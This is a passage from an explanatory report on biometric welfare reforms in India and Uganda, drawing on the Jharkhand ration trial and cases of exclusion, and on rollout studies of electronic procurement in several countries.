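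Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that the number of people receiving nothing rose by 1.2 to 1.7 million in the first month. The lower figure assumes that districts outside the trial behaved like the late group, and the higher figure assumes that they behaved like the early group. Including the 300,000 people whom authentication had already cut off, an estimated 1.5 to 2 million people lost benefits at some point. They kept this range in their 2025 article.

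The digital records also overstated how much grain people received. Households told interviewers that they had taken home less than they had signed for with their fingerprints, as the dealer model predicts. A ministry that checked only the transaction log would count grain kept by the dealer as delivered to households.

Reconciliation also gave other officials some influence over who got grain. The state cut deliveries to dealers with large recorded stocks, but by less than its own formula required, and by October it was enforcing the rule only weakly. According to anecdotal reports, dealers asked for adjustments or exceptions and often got them. If so, some of the discretion the shops had lost moved to whoever could grant an exception. Officials could also remove families from the list. Between October 2016 and May 2018 they deleted 6 percent of ration cards, about three times the proportion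 of the previous two years, and the researchers found that 88 percent of those cards belonged to real households.

### What a clean slate might have done

The researchers blame most of this harm on the decision to charge dealers for old stock. To estimate the effect of reconciliation without that charge, they relied on the lottery, which had left early shops with larger recorded balances than late ones. They measured how the effect changed with the size of the balance, then calculated it for a shop with a balance of zero.

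For such a shop, the government would have sent 59 rupees less per card. On this estimate, dealers would have borne the whole cut, since customers would have received 7 rupees more, an increase too small to distinguish from no change. Leakage would have fallen by 66 rupees, which is 13.4 percent of the value the government had been sending and 77 percent of the previous leakage.

This would mean that the pressure on dealers to take more from paying customers, as their other income disappeared, was weak in practice. The calculation assumes that early and late shops responded differently only because of their recorded balances. Dealers who had used the machine for nine more months may also have learned how to get exceptions, or how to persuade customers to sign for more than they got. However, the researchers did not have to extrapolate far, because 15 percent of shops had balances below a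 tenth of one month's entitlement.

Writing off the missing grain would have meant letting dealers keep the profits from selling it. That may be hard to defend in public, but recipients lost a great deal of food because the government refused to do it, and the dealers do not seem to have bought grain to replace what was missing.

### Why the two states got different results

The machines checked fingerprints and produced records in both states, but one difference was the kind of theft. In Andhra Pradesh, officials drew wages in the names of people who often knew nothing about it, and requiring those people to be present makes that harder. In Jharkhand, most of the missing rations belonged to real families who wanted them, and checking their identity did not make the dealer hand over the grain. Many of these families had gone to the shop and come away with nothing, and others did not try because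 they expected to fail.

The reforms also differed in whether they replaced the middlemen. Andhra Pradesh moved the job of paying people from the post office and village officials to new agents, who periodically had to settle their cash balances with a local bank. Jharkhand gave the fingerprint machines to the same dealers who had been diverting the grain. Replacing the middlemen may matter as much as checking fingerprints, though neither trial tested it separately.

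The two reforms also differed in who received the savings. Andhra Pradesh went on spending as much as before, so the money officials could no longer take went to workers and pensioners. Jharkhand reduced its deliveries, so the savings went to the government. A finance ministry that looked only at its own spending would have seen no savings in Andhra Pradesh, although leakage had fallen by two-fifths, and large savings in Jharkhand, although up to half of them came out of recipients' rations. According to Muralidharan and colleagues, officials in Jharkhand often cited the lower deliveries as proof of lower leakage.

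### Overrides

Andhra Pradesh never made fingerprint checks compulsory. People without cards could still collect their money, and so could cardholders whose fingerprint check failed or whose agent's machine broke down. Muralidharan and colleagues at first regarded this as a loophole, but came to suspect that it was an important reason the reform did so little harm.

A manual override deliberately leaves some discretion in the system. The paying agent can use it to pay a laborer with worn fingertips, but she or a corrupt official can also use it to collect money for a ghost household. People in Andhra Pradesh probably used it for both. Ghosts made up 11 percent of households in the employment-scheme sample from the late sub-districts, and the reform did not significantly reduce them. Since leakage still fell a good deal, it seems reasonable to tolerate some ghosts in order to keep paying real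 people.

The evidence that the override explains the difference between the two states' results is indirect, because neither lottery assigned overrides and the states differed in other ways. Jharkhand moved far faster, had a weaker administration and handed out grain instead of cash. But results within each state also suggest that the override mattered. In Andhra Pradesh villages that had switched, people without cards collected their wages as quickly as people with them. In Jharkhand, the losses from authentication fell mainly on families that the machine could not list and that had no effective alternative. A study of ration shops by Aadil and colleagues (2019), which Muralidharan and colleagues cite, found few reports of exclusion in Krishna, a district of Andhra Pradesh where shops had several kinds of override.

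Even so, an override would not have prevented most of the harm in Jharkhand. At best, it could have helped the roughly 300,000 people who lost their rations through authentication. The other 1.2 to 1.7 million got nothing after the state cut deliveries because of old stock, and a paper register would not have helped them because the shops had no grain. An override may also work less well with a ration dealer than with a paying agent, because a dealer could record manual sales to customers who never came and keep their food. This would be harder if someone who does not profit from the grain had to approve the override, but that person would then decide who gets rations, and customers might have to wait for approval.

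In September 2018, India's Supreme Court ruled that governments could require Aadhaar for welfare benefits but told them to provide overrides. The Andhra Pradesh results support that condition and also suggest that a slow rollout helps. Two years into its reform, Andhra Pradesh still made about half its payments to people without cards, while in Jharkhand about nine in ten households were using the machines within six months. Jharkhand needed time to link identity numbers to ration cards, but by May 2018 almost every card in the trial area had at least one linked number, so a later start would have spared many of the families whom the machine could not list.

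### Reforms that governments suspended

Governments can also lose interest in a system that works, or give in to people it has hurt. Better attendance records are of little use if supervisors will not act on them. Muralidharan and colleagues report that a scheme to monitor nurses' attendance, studied by Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster (2008), failed when it passed from a nonprofit's pilot to the government, because vested interests subverted it. In another experiment, time-stamped photographs combined with pay incentives raised teachers' attendance, but the schools belonged to a nonprofit that wanted the rule enforced.

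In the state of Bihar, a reform changed how officials in the employment scheme reported spending and received money. Banerjee, Duflo, Imbert, Mathew and Pande found in an experiment that it reduced corruption. The reform dealt with the flow of money instead of the recipient's identity, so fingerprints are not the only way to limit what officials can take. It may also be easier on villagers, who do not have to pass a new check to get paid. The government later suspended the reform.

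The national government's cooking gas reform was closer to Smartcards. The government paid the subsidy into bank accounts linked to Aadhaar, so a household had to be identifiable to receive it. Prabhat Barnwal compared changes in places the reform had reached with changes elsewhere and found a substantial fall in government spending, which he attributed to fewer ghost beneficiaries. The study was a natural experiment, not a randomized trial. It also had no matching household survey, so, as Muralidharan and colleagues point out, some of the saving may have come from real families who lost their subsidy. In Jharkhand, where deliveries fell similarly, the survey showed that recipients had borne part of the cut. The government suspended the gas reform too.

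Andhra Pradesh came close to doing the same with Smartcards in 2013. Local officials, who were losing money, passed on complaints about the cards far more often than praise, and political leaders began to doubt the project. They kept it partly because of the trial results and the survey showing that recipients liked it. Muralidharan and colleagues write that such suspensions recur in India. An anti-corruption reform often hurts a few well-connected people, while each person it helps may gain only a few rupees a week and has little reason to lobby for it.

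The pause in Jharkhand is harder to blame on vested interests alone. The state suspended reconciliation in November 2017, after four months, and brought it back the following year. Dealers had opposed it, but so had many of their customers, and only 44 percent of the households surveyed had a favorable opinion of the reforms. Many of those customers had gone without food. Officials in the state capital can find it hard to tell whether a complaint comes from a dealer protecting his income or a family with no rice, especially when the dealer passes on the family's complaint. Without surveying households, a minister may stop a reform that is helping them or continue one that is not.

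## Household surveys and case investigations of people cut off from benefits

In the Jharkhand trial, fingerprint checks and reduced deliveries left more families without grain. These averages show little about how a particular family lost its ration or who could have restored it, so economists, activists and reporters have interviewed people who went without. The interviews provide strong evidence of how people lose benefits, but weaker evidence of how many would also have lost them under paper records.

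### The 2017 survey in Jharkhand

Jean Drèze, Reetika Khera and a group of student volunteers surveyed villages in Jharkhand in June 2017, when about 80 percent of the state's ration shops required fingerprints. According to Ideas for India, they sampled 890 randomly selected households in 32 villages in eight districts. Drèze and Khera published the results with Nazar Khalid and Anmol Somanchi as "Pain without Gain". Kotwal and Ramaswami, in *Aadhaar that doesn't exclude*, cite the survey's estimate that exclusion was as high as 20 percent where every sale needed a fingerprint match.

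The machines may not account for all of that 20 percent. In the trial, 15 percent of households got nothing in a given month without the machines, which added only 2.4 percentage points. Villages without the fingerprint requirement provide some comparison, but the state did not choose them at random. A sample of 32 villages is also small if one dealer or one dead phone mast can cut off a whole village.

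The survey also covered quantity fraud. Drèze (2017) reports in *Aadhaar or else* that dealers kept about 7 percent of people's rations both before and after the machines arrived. The earlier figure depends on what households remembered, but it agrees with the trial.

Sales records give larger numbers. *Aadhaar-based Biometric Authentication for PDS and Food Security* (Menon 2017) found that only 52 percent of cardholding households in Ranchi district bought their ration in August 2016, when the checks became compulsory. Business Standard's *PDS focus should be on people, not fingerprints* reported that 2.5 million families in Rajasthan, over a quarter of cardholders, had been unable to draw rations since the checks became compulsory there. After the government withdrew the manual override in 2017, another 500,000 families disappeared from the sales records. Some were probably real families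 with worn fingertips, but dealers may have invented some of the manual sales, which would also disappear. Finding out how many of the 500,000 families went hungry would require visiting them.

The machines also gave dealers new excuses for withholding grain. In the village of Beltoli, a dealer told people that only family members with a linked Aadhaar number were entitled to grain. Drèze writes that, judging from 25 testimonies, this let the dealer hand out 60 percent of the ration while recording all of it. Other dealers told customers it was "Modi's wish" that they give a fingerprint once without getting any rice. Some told customers that their fingerprints had failed when they had not. Drèze concludes that people came to depend more on the dealer, because he knew the rules and they did not. If Drèze is right, the reform increased the discretion of the dealers it was meant to control,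 though testimonies from a few villages can't show how often this happened.

Kotwal and Ramaswami, who had been enthusiastic about Aadhaar, suggested taking the fingerprint check away from the dealer. Under a plan that the state of Madhya Pradesh drew up and then dropped, outside agencies would have checked fingerprints once a year and given households bar-coded coupons to spend at ration shops. The agencies' commission would have risen with volume, so they would have had a reason to include people, whether or not those people were entitled.

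### How a person loses a benefit

Problems often start before people reach the shop. Khera (2019), in *Aadhaar Failures*, describes dozens of cases from around India. Sanni Tuti could not link an Aadhaar number to a benefit because of a misspelled name. Laxman Parhaiya was willing to link his, but someone demanded 120 rupees to do it. Mangri Pahnain went 13 months without a pension because nobody had linked her bank account.

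A household whose number is linked must still pass the fingerprint check every month. This takes a working machine, a connection, a server that responds, and a fingerprint that still matches the one on record. Bonjh Hembrom, an 88-year-old farmer in Jharkhand, told The Wire that he went home without grain because age had worn his fingertips smooth. The dealer in his village said he rubbed hand sanitizer on old people's fingers and tried each finger in turn. He apparently wanted to serve these customers but could not, so the machine had removed discretion that they needed him to have.

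Hembrom had no mobile phone, so he could not use a one-time password instead. *State of Aadhaar* (Totapally, Sonderegger et al., 2019), a national survey, found that only 39 percent of adults with an Aadhaar number had linked a correct phone number to it. About two-thirds of people whose fingerprints failed when they tried to collect rations or pensions could not prove their identity any other way.

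People can also ask to have new fingerprints recorded, which The Wire reported cost 100 rupees, or 700 for a home visit. Sukra Oram, a woman in her eighties in the state of Odisha, could not press her bent fingers flat on the scanner, and she went without rations and pension for the last 16 months of her life. A home visit would have cost more than half of the 1,200-rupee pension she was trying to collect. In Delhi, Khera and a colleague surveyed 288 people at Aadhaar correction centers, and 40 percent of those facing exclusion because of errors had needed more than one visit.

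People cut off by mistake struggle to find an office that can correct it. The ration dealer cannot change the record, and local staff often do not know what the error codes mean, according to Khera. The Unique Identification Authority of India, which runs Aadhaar, does not explain why a match failed and maintains that it only provides a platform for other ministries. India's national auditor reported in 2022 that the authority took no responsibility for badly captured biometrics and left people to get them corrected. Devaki Bai, an 80-year-old in Delhi, wrote to the local magistrate and got no answer. She recovered her rations only after an activist filed a freedom-of-information request to have someone else collect them. Even people who get their pensions back often lose the money for the months they missed.

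### Cancelled cards and hunger deaths

Few officials could restore a ration, but on March 27, 2017, Jharkhand's chief secretary, the state's top civil servant, announced that ration cards with no linked Aadhaar number would become void on April 5. The government later gave totals for the cancelled cards ranging from 300,000 to 1.16 million, and described the cards as fake. No village clerk had ever had the power to remove so many families, so in this case discretion over the list had clearly moved upward.

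Most of the cancelled cards were not fake. Drèze reported that checks in three sub-districts found most of the cardholders alive and eligible. The trial similarly found that 88 percent of cancelled cards belonged to real households, a figure The Wire reports was based on 213 cards. Probably few of these households were too well off to qualify, because most rural households in Jharkhand are eligible.

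Santoshi Kumari, 11, died in Simdega district on September 28, 2017. Activists and neighbors said that she had been asking for rice and that her family had lost its ration because it had not linked its Aadhaar number. The government said she died of malaria, but the state's food minister confirmed that officials had cancelled the family's ration card because it was not linked to Aadhaar. Hunger and malaria could both have contributed to her death, since hunger makes a child less able to survive an infection.

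By 2019 Khera, Siraj Dutta and other activists had documented 42 hunger-related deaths since 2017 that they blamed on compulsory Aadhaar. Such lists include only cases that reach activists and journalists. This one omits unreported deaths, as well as deaths in earlier years in families that had lost a ration through a dealer's theft or a clerk's mistake, so it cannot show whether hunger deaths became more common. An investigator can often establish that a family had no ration and why, which is enough to show that the policy was reckless, but it is much harder to establish that the ration would have saved someone's life.

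Activists also surveyed 324 households of the Parhaiya, a poor tribal community, in 15 villages of Latehar district. Scroll reported that 42 percent had faced problems with Aadhaar and nearly 43 percent had missed meals in the previous three months because there was no food at home. The households that had problems with Aadhaar may not be the ones that missed meals.

### How much exclusion is digital?

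A common reply to such cases is that most people who go without benefits do so for reasons unrelated to Aadhaar. The best evidence for this comes from the 2019 *State of Aadhaar* surveys. Totapally and colleagues at the consulting firm Dalberg gave a ten-minute questionnaire to 147,868 respondents in an existing household panel and interviewed another 19,209 people for 45 minutes each. Omidyar Network India, which invests in digital identity companies, paid for the work.

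| What people reported | Because of Aadhaar | For other reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Lost a ration card, job card or pension they used to have | 0.8% | 3.3% (3.5% elsewhere in *State of Aadhaar*) |
| Could not get one, or lost one | 2.5% | 22% |
| Job-card holders who got no work the last time they tried | 1% | 31% |
| Pensioners who missed their last expected payment | 0.5% | 5.7% |

Rations show the same pattern. On their last attempt, 22 percent of ration users went without, but only 1.5 percent went without after a failed fingerprint check. An earlier survey of three states by the research group IDinsight found that Aadhaar problems had kept 2.2 percent of beneficiaries from getting rations in rural Rajasthan, and 0.8 percent each in rural Andhra Pradesh and West Bengal, according to The Week's *Aadhaar leads to exclusion, denial of benefits* (2018). The Center for Global Development compared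 Rajasthan's 2.2 percent with the 6.5 percent who went without for other reasons, such as shops running out of stock. Even at these rates, IDinsight's results implied that about 2 million people a month in the three states were losing rations because of Aadhaar.

The reply is probably right about the proportions, though they are less certain than the table suggests. Of the 19 percent of pensioners who missed a payment, about two-thirds could not name a cause. If an official cancels a family's card because it isn't linked to Aadhaar, the family may know only that its name is no longer on the list. People can also wrongly blame the technology, as when a dealer steals the grain and tells them the fingerprint reader failed. And some people do not think of a missed ration as a denial. Prashant, a driver in Bangalore, told the interviewers, "We can't fight over every small thing," though he had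 missed two months of rations because of a linking delay and still lost some every few months.

Even exactly correct proportions would not rebut the main objection to the machines, which is that losses from authentication came on top of existing ones. Shops ran out of grain before there were fingerprint readers. Defending the machines would require showing that they reduced other losses by more than they added. The 2019 surveys cannot show whether they did because they have no comparison group, and in the Jharkhand trial the machines alone did not reduce theft.

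The losses also fall on people who are already badly off. Among Aadhaar holders with only a first-grade education, 3.6 percent said Aadhaar problems had kept them from rations, public work or a pension, compared with 1.9 percent of those who had finished tenth grade. About 30 percent of homeless people had no Aadhaar number, and most of them wanted one.

The reply is strongest on the outdated census, a cause of exclusion that no fingerprint reader could fix. The law promises cheap grain to about 67 percent of the population. *Frozen in Place* (The India Forum, 2025) explains that the central government still calculates this from the 2011 census. That gives roughly 814 million people, while 67 percent of today's 1.4 billion would be about 940 million, so the old census may be keeping well over 100 million people off the lists. A government with paper records could also have kept using old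 census figures. But officials in Delhi made this choice, and states that want to cover more people have to pay for them and mostly run a second arrangement alongside the national platform.

### The government's case and its savings figures

Many beneficiaries agree with the government that Aadhaar helps them. In the 2019 survey, 92 percent of respondents were satisfied with it, as were 67 percent of those who had lost a service because of it. About half of all respondents had used it to get some service for the first time, and 80 percent of welfare recipients thought it had made their benefits more reliable. The Center for Global Development reported that 87 percent of respondents in IDinsight's three states supported compulsory linking for government benefits. Panigrahi (2020) objects in *#MarginalizedAadhaar* that interviews with marginalized communities give a different picture. Both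 findings can be true, because the people who lose most are too few to affect a national average much. Still, the survey is strong evidence that most Indians do not regard Aadhaar as a burden.

The savings figures are less persuasive. Moneylife's *20 lakh people from 3 states denied ration due to #Aadhaar* reports that the government claimed Aadhaar had saved 830 billion rupees, and that IDinsight questioned the figure. By April 2025 the government's press office put total savings from direct benefit transfers at 3.48 trillion rupees, more than half from food subsidies. Deleted names may account for part of such totals. Ideas for India reports that in September 2017 Jharkhand's government listed its cancellation of "fake ration cards" among its major achievements. If officials count every deletion as a saving, the total is the number of names removed multiplied by the benefit previously paid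 under each name.

In Jharkhand, a ration card was worth about 579 rupees a month in 2017, so cancelling 100 cards would save about 695,000 rupees a year. If only 12 of the 100 were fake, as in the trial sample, about 83,000 rupees of this would come from stopping fraud. The rest would be the value of food that real households no longer received. The share of fakes may be higher in other states, but the government would need to visit a sample of the households whose cards were cancelled to find out. Without such a check, officials who mistakenly cancelled more real households' cards would appear to save more money.

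### India's rules in 2025 and 2026

India has since extended biometric checks to more programs. From January 2024, the employment scheme paid wages only through Aadhaar, which sends money to the bank account most recently linked to a worker's Aadhaar number. Khera had warned that this could redirect wages to an account the worker did not know about. The push to link workers also coincided with mass deletions. The rural development ministry told parliament in 2023 that states had removed about 52 million workers from the lists in the 2022–23 financial year, up from about 15 million the year before, for reasons such as duplicate entries, deaths and families moving away. Since July 2025, the women and children's ministry has required face recognition before childcare centers give take-home food to pregnant women, nursing mothers and families with small children. This should make it harder to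 record food for women who never came, but it could also stop a relative from collecting food for a woman who has just given birth.

On July 1, 2026, a new law replaced the employment guarantee. It raised the guaranteed days of work from 100 to 125 a year, according to the government's Press Information Bureau. The preamble of the law, *Viksit Bharat—Guarantee for Rozgar and Ajeevika Mission (Gramin)* (Parliament of India, 2025), calls for "biometric authentication at various levels" and for artificial intelligence in planning, audits and fraud control. Officials say the AI will flag suspicious cases and people will make the final decision, according to *AI to drive planning, audits, fraud detection under VB-G RAM G* (Hindustan Times, 2026).

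The government has tried to prevent a repeat of the exclusions in Jharkhand. In August 2026 it relaxed the rules so that technical faults would not cut off real workers, according to Andhrajyothy's *VBG RAMG DBT Rules Relaxed* (2026). Later that month it said that an electronic identity check, which about 5.7 million workers had been unable to complete, was not compulsory, according to Madhyamam's *E-KYC is not mandatory* (2026). But in September a district in Bihar was still telling workers they could lose their benefits without the check, and 19,653 checks were outstanding there, according to Jagran's *Laborers complete VB-G RAM G e-KYC to get benefits* (2026). A worker in that district is exempt only if the local office chooses to honor the exemption, so the office has kept considerable discretion.

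In October the rural development minister launched a new version of the attendance app, meant to stop supervisors from recording workers who never came. Jagran's *Upgraded app to prevent fake attendance* (2026) listed face verification among its features. In Andhra Pradesh the Field Assistant had kept control of the attendance sheet even after Smartcards, so this check is aimed at a real gap. IANS's *10.88 crore active workers registered under 'VB-G RAM G' scheme* (2026) reported that the government called the change to the new scheme "seamless and disruption-free". The government cited the numbers of workers, workdays and payments, but these don't measure how many people the new checks had turned away.

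### Uganda

Uganda's government required a national ID card for many services, including a grant of 25,000 shillings a month, about seven dollars, for people aged 80 and over. In 2021 the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice at New York University and two Ugandan organizations, the Initiative for Social and Economic Rights and Unwanted Witness, published *Chased Away and Left to Die*, an investigation that estimated that up to a third of adults had no card. The researchers interviewed older people who could not get the grant because they had no card or their card showed the wrong age, and women whom health centers had turned away.

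In Uganda, a wrong birth date matters more than a wrong spelling because age decides who gets the grant, and many people born in the 1930s have no birth certificate to correct the date with. Before the card, a local official who knew the family might have vouched for an old man's age, or taken a bribe to add ten years to it. As in Jharkhand, the interviews cannot show how many people the older system left out. In 2022, Ugandan organizations asked a court to let people use other forms of identification for health care and the grant. Allowing this would return some discretion to the nurse and the grant officer, who would have to decide which papers to accept.

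## Rollout studies of electronic procurement

Governments also lose money when they buy things. An official who chooses which firm builds a road can take a bribe for the contract, and the firm can recover the bribe by charging more or using less tar. Since the early 2000s, many governments have moved part of this buying online, often a few offices or states at a time, which lets researchers compare early and late adopters. In India and Indonesia, the government paid about as much as before but got better roads or fewer late projects. In Bangladesh and Ukraine, prices seem to have fallen, though researchers compared them with cost estimates that officials had written.

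### From specification to final payment

In India's national rural roads program, engineers specify a road and estimate its cost, then the state's roads department approves and advertises the project. Firms get the bidding documents and submit a technical bid covering their experience and current workload, and a separate financial bid giving their price. Officials open the technical bids first and reject the firms they judge unfit. They then open the remaining financial bids, and the lowest price wins. While the winning firm builds the road, officials inspect the work, approve changes and pay.

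People can interfere at every step of procurement. *Can Electronic Procurement Improve Infrastructure Provision?* (Lewis-Faupel, Neggers and colleagues, 2016) reports that under the paper system, contractors complained of intimidation when they tried to submit bids, and of officials who altered bids, looked at them early or deliberately lost them. An electronic platform mostly changes the middle of the process.

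| Step | What a platform usually changes | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Specification and cost estimate | Nothing | What to buy, at what estimated cost, and in how many contracts |
| Advertisement and documents | Any registered firm can find the notice and download the papers | Whether to hold an open tender at all |
| Submission | Firms upload their bids | Whether rivals agree on prices beforehand |
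| Opening | The software keeps prices sealed until the technical evaluation is over | Who has access to the sealed bids |
| Technical evaluation | The result stays on record | Which firms qualify |
| Contract, inspection and payment | Often nothing | Which changes to allow, which work to accept, when to pay |

When bidding moves online, a clerk can no longer turn away an unwelcome firm by claiming to have run out of forms, and thugs can no longer block bidders at the office door. The engineers who judge the technical bids keep most of their discretion. The Indian software hides firms' names until the engineers have finished, but in a district with only a few road builders, a firm's list of past projects probably identifies it.

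### Roads in India and public works in Indonesia

Lewis-Faupel and colleagues used the staggered rollout of electronic procurement in India and Indonesia to estimate its effects. In India, they studied rural roads in 27 states and territories from 2000 to 2009. Nine of these adopted electronic tendering, beginning with Andhra Pradesh in 2004. Indonesia's public works ministry introduced its system in Jakarta in 2004 and extended it to 33 provincial offices over the next five years. Indonesian firms could download documents and ask questions online but still had to deliver final bids by hand.

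The Indian states chose when to adopt electronic procurement, and Andhra Pradesh was already a leader in technology, so the early states may have been improving anyway. Changes in contract values at the start of the data did not predict when a state or province adopted. This suggests that adoption did not follow existing price trends, but it does not test whether road quality was already rising.

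Electronic tendering did not measurably lower what India paid. Contract values rose by an estimated 2 percent or so, which could easily be chance, and the data rule out a fall of more than about 3 percent. Final payments, which include later changes to the contract, were 2.5 percent lower, also within the range of chance. In Indonesia, the estimated falls were about 5 percent for construction and 2 percent for consulting work such as design and supervision. Neither was statistically significant, but the construction estimate is imprecise enough that a fall of up to 14 percent is possible. The evidence that prices did not change is therefore much stronger for India.

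Electronic tendering improved the quality of finished roads in the Indian program, where retired engineers from other states inspect a random selection of roads. Under paper tendering, 83 percent of finished roads were satisfactory at the first inspection, and electronic tendering raised this by 12 percentage points. However, there was no clear improvement when the researchers included roads still under construction, which made up most of those inspected. They argue that an unfinished road is harder to judge, and they found no sign that contractors were abandoning more projects. Their explanation is plausible, but the result depends on finished roads, which were only about a sixth of the inspected projects.

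Indonesia had no comparable inspections, so the researchers looked at delays instead. About 5 percent of construction projects finished on time under the old system and about 20 percent under the new one. The difference is only borderline statistically significant, and the average delay did not clearly shrink. In India, contractors finished late as often as before.

In both countries, more contracts went to firms from elsewhere. The share of Indian contracts won by a firm from the same district fell by 11 percentage points, from 58 percent. In Indonesian consulting, the share won by firms from the same province fell by 23 points, from 65 percent, although the estimate is imprecise. The share changed little in Indonesian construction, probably because moving an asphalt plant between islands costs far more than moving an engineer. Most of the new winners in consulting had won ministry contracts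 before and were now winning them in other provinces.

The researchers also estimated how well each contractor usually performed, then checked whether the better ones won more often after procurement went electronic. In India, the shift to better contractors accounted for between half and four-fifths of the improvement in finished roads. In Indonesia, it accounted for about a third of the reduction in late projects, and the rest came from the same contractors finishing on time more often.

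These results suggest that electronic procurement removed officials' discretion at the point where firms collect documents and submit bids. The study has no data on the people who ran the portals. The role of such people grows as governments automate more of the tender process, as Albania proposed to do in 2025 with an AI "minister" built by a state agency.

### Why better roads did not cost less

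The average number of bids per tender did not rise in either country, so we would not expect competition to have lowered prices. In the four Indian states with bidding data, officials judged an average of 1.7 bids per tender to be technically qualified. A firm with so few rivals has little reason to bid far below the official estimate. An Indian department also needs national permission to pay more than the estimate, so most prices end up just under it.

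Suppose engineers estimate that a road will cost 10 million rupees. Under paper tendering, a local firm keeps its rivals away and bids 9.9 million. It spends 7 million on a road that is too thin and shares the other 2.9 million with officials. Once the tender is online, a better firm from the next district bids 9.8 million and spends 8.5 million on a road that passes inspection. The price falls by only about 1 percent, but the villagers get a road worth 1.5 million more, and the local firm and the officials lose the 2.9 million they had shared.

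Distance may also have kept prices up, because an outside firm has to bring in workers and machines. Since the lowest qualified bid must win, firms have an incentive to profit by skimping on materials. Lewis-Faupel and colleagues call electronic tendering a "partial reform" because it left this rule in place, along with officials' discretion over who qualifies.

### Bangladesh: larger discounts and a new secret to sell

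Bangladesh launched its national electronic procurement platform in June 2011. Abdallah (2015) reports that under the paper system, firms without political connections were often forced to stay out of local tenders. He compared offices of one public agency that joined the platform at different times and found that the platform lowered prices relative to the agency's cost estimates by at least 10.25 percent. A London School of Economics summary (LSE 2016) reports a reduction of 11.85 to 13.5 percent and adds that, unlike in India, the extra competition came more from local firms than from firms across the country.

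*Introducing E-Procurement in Bangladesh* (Blum, Datta and colleagues, 2023) compares electronic and paper tenders from 2011 to 2016, matching contracts from the same offices and years. Electronic tenders attracted 1.6 to 2.2 more bidders and were 8 to 13.5 percentage points less likely to receive only one bid. Firms offered discounts 7 to 8 points larger, and officials took 16 to 19 fewer days to get from the advertisement to a signed contract. The government saved an estimated total of at least 460 million dollars on the tenders studied.

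The two systems ran side by side in these years, however, so an official who wanted to favor a firm could have kept the tender on paper. The comparison would then overstate the platform's effect. Discounts are also an imperfect measure of savings because they are calculated from estimates that engineers write. If an engineer raises an estimate from 10 million taka to 11 million, a price of 9.9 million becomes a 10 percent discount instead of a 1 percent one, without saving the treasury anything. This would bias the comparison only if engineers inflated electronic estimates more than paper ones, which they might do if they expected stronger bidding.

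Since December 2016, the government has required officials to reject any bid in an open tender for construction work that is more than 10 percent above or below the estimate. Islam, Rahman and Alam (2023) report in *e-Government Procurement in Bangladesh*, a study for the anti-corruption group Transparency International Bangladesh, that firms now use improper means to find out the estimate. If the estimate is 10 million taka, a firm that knows this figure can bid exactly 9 million, and nobody can validly undercut it. The estimate is therefore worth much more to bidders than before, and anyone who knows it can sell it. The platform did not create this power, but it does not stop an engineer from passing on the estimate by telephone.

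Bangladesh also uses limited tendering, in which the office publishes its estimate and firms may bid within 5 percent of it. If several firms bid the same price, a lottery picks the winner. Islam and colleagues found an average of 48 bids in these tenders, compared with 3.5 in open ones. Any firm can work out the lowest permitted price and bid it, so the large number of bids is not a sign of strong competition. The lottery removes the official's discretion over who wins, but a more efficient firm cannot win by offering a lower price.

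Islam and colleagues examined 455,633 electronic contracts from 2012 to early 2023, about a fifth of which had only one bidder. They describe a generally rising trend in that share, but it was 17 percent in 2013, 23 percent in 2018 and 18 percent in 2022, so a steady direction is hard to see. The largest 5 percent of contractors increased their share of the business from 18 percent in 2013 to 31 percent in 2022. Efficient firms may have expanded, as in India, or well-connected ones may have found ways to control the new system. An earlier study by the same organization found that political influence and collusion were still central to winning work.

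Islam and colleagues say that only 20 to 35 percent of Bangladesh's procurement spending goes through the platform and that nearly all high-value contracts remain outside it. A minister who wants to reward a large construction company may therefore never need to use the platform.

### Ukraine: open data and an uncertain saving

Ukraine began testing its platform, ProZorro, in February 2015 and required all public bodies to use it from August 2016. Firms bid in an electronic auction, and the public can see who bid and how much. *Examining the Impact of E-Procurement in Ukraine* (Kovalchuk, Kenny and Snyder, 2019) covers about 77,000 larger competitive purchases made before or after the change. The average price was 9.4 percent below the official estimate before ProZorro and 12.7 percent below it afterwards. The time from tender to contract fell from 49 days to 45.

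The average number of bids barely changed, from 2.79 before the reform to 2.74 after. Kovalchuk and colleagues found an increase once they allowed for trends over time, but every public body had to switch within about a year and a half, so they had no lasting comparison group. The reform also banned awards above the estimated price. This alone would increase the average discount even if firms bid as before, because those awards would drop out of the average.

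ProZorro may have done more for smaller purchases, which nobody had recorded centrally before. Kovalchuk and colleagues cite a report that the share of spending awarded through competition rose from 24.5 percent in 2015 to 70.3 percent in 2017, but they warn that the 2015 figure covers only large contracts. *The Prozorro Impact* (Kyiv School of Economics, 2022), which introduces a study of 40 commonly purchased groups of goods, acknowledged that the amount of money the system saved had not yet been confirmed with evidence.

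### The steps left to people

An official who can no longer turn a firm away can still write the requirements so that only one firm meets them. Lewis-Faupel and colleagues think this was rare for Indian roads, because national guidelines largely fix the specifications. An office buying medical equipment or software has much more freedom, and it can be hard to tell whether a narrow requirement reflects a real need. Single bids are at best indirect evidence of tailored requirements. The engineer's office in Noakhali Sadar, Bangladesh, awarded 154 contracts through the platform, each with a single bidder. The office may have tailored the requirements, but an agreement among contractors or threats against outsiders could also have produced single bids.

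Officials can also choose a less competitive procedure. Bangladeshi law reserves limited tendering for specialized work, standardized brands and contracts too small to justify a full evaluation. Yet offices used it for 43 percent of electronic contracts, and most of these were for ordinary repairs, maintenance and construction.

Officials can split a contract to keep each part below the value at which a stricter procedure applies. Some Indian states continued to process smaller road contracts on paper, and in Odisha the limit was 10 million rupees. An official there could divide a road worth 15 million into two contracts of 7.5 million and avoid the electronic platform. Lewis-Faupel and colleagues found no significant change in the number of road projects after states adopted electronic tendering, but their estimate is too imprecise to rule out a large one. Asher and Novosad provide clearer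 evidence that people in this program respond to thresholds. They found that someone had manipulated the population figures of villages near the cut-offs of 500 and 1,000 residents, which determined which villages were entitled to a road.

The best evidence concerns disqualification. Lewis-Faupel and colleagues examined a random sample of 188 road contracts that Uttar Pradesh awarded through paper-based bidding between 2001 and 2005. Only 33 attracted more than one bidder. Officials disqualified bidders in 24 of those, and each time only one firm remained.

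Lehne, Shapiro and Vanden Eynde (2019), in *Tender competitiveness and project performance in India's PMGSY scheme*, looked for the same pattern in later tenders from the rural roads program in six states, almost all of them electronic. Even so, 44 percent of tenders had a single bidder, and no more than 35 percent in any state ended in price competition between two or more firms. A firm was 12 percentage points less likely to qualify if one other firm had qualified, and 8 points less likely when the researchers compared the same firm's results in different tenders. If engineers judged each firm on its merits, its chance of qualifying would not depend on whether a rival had qualified.

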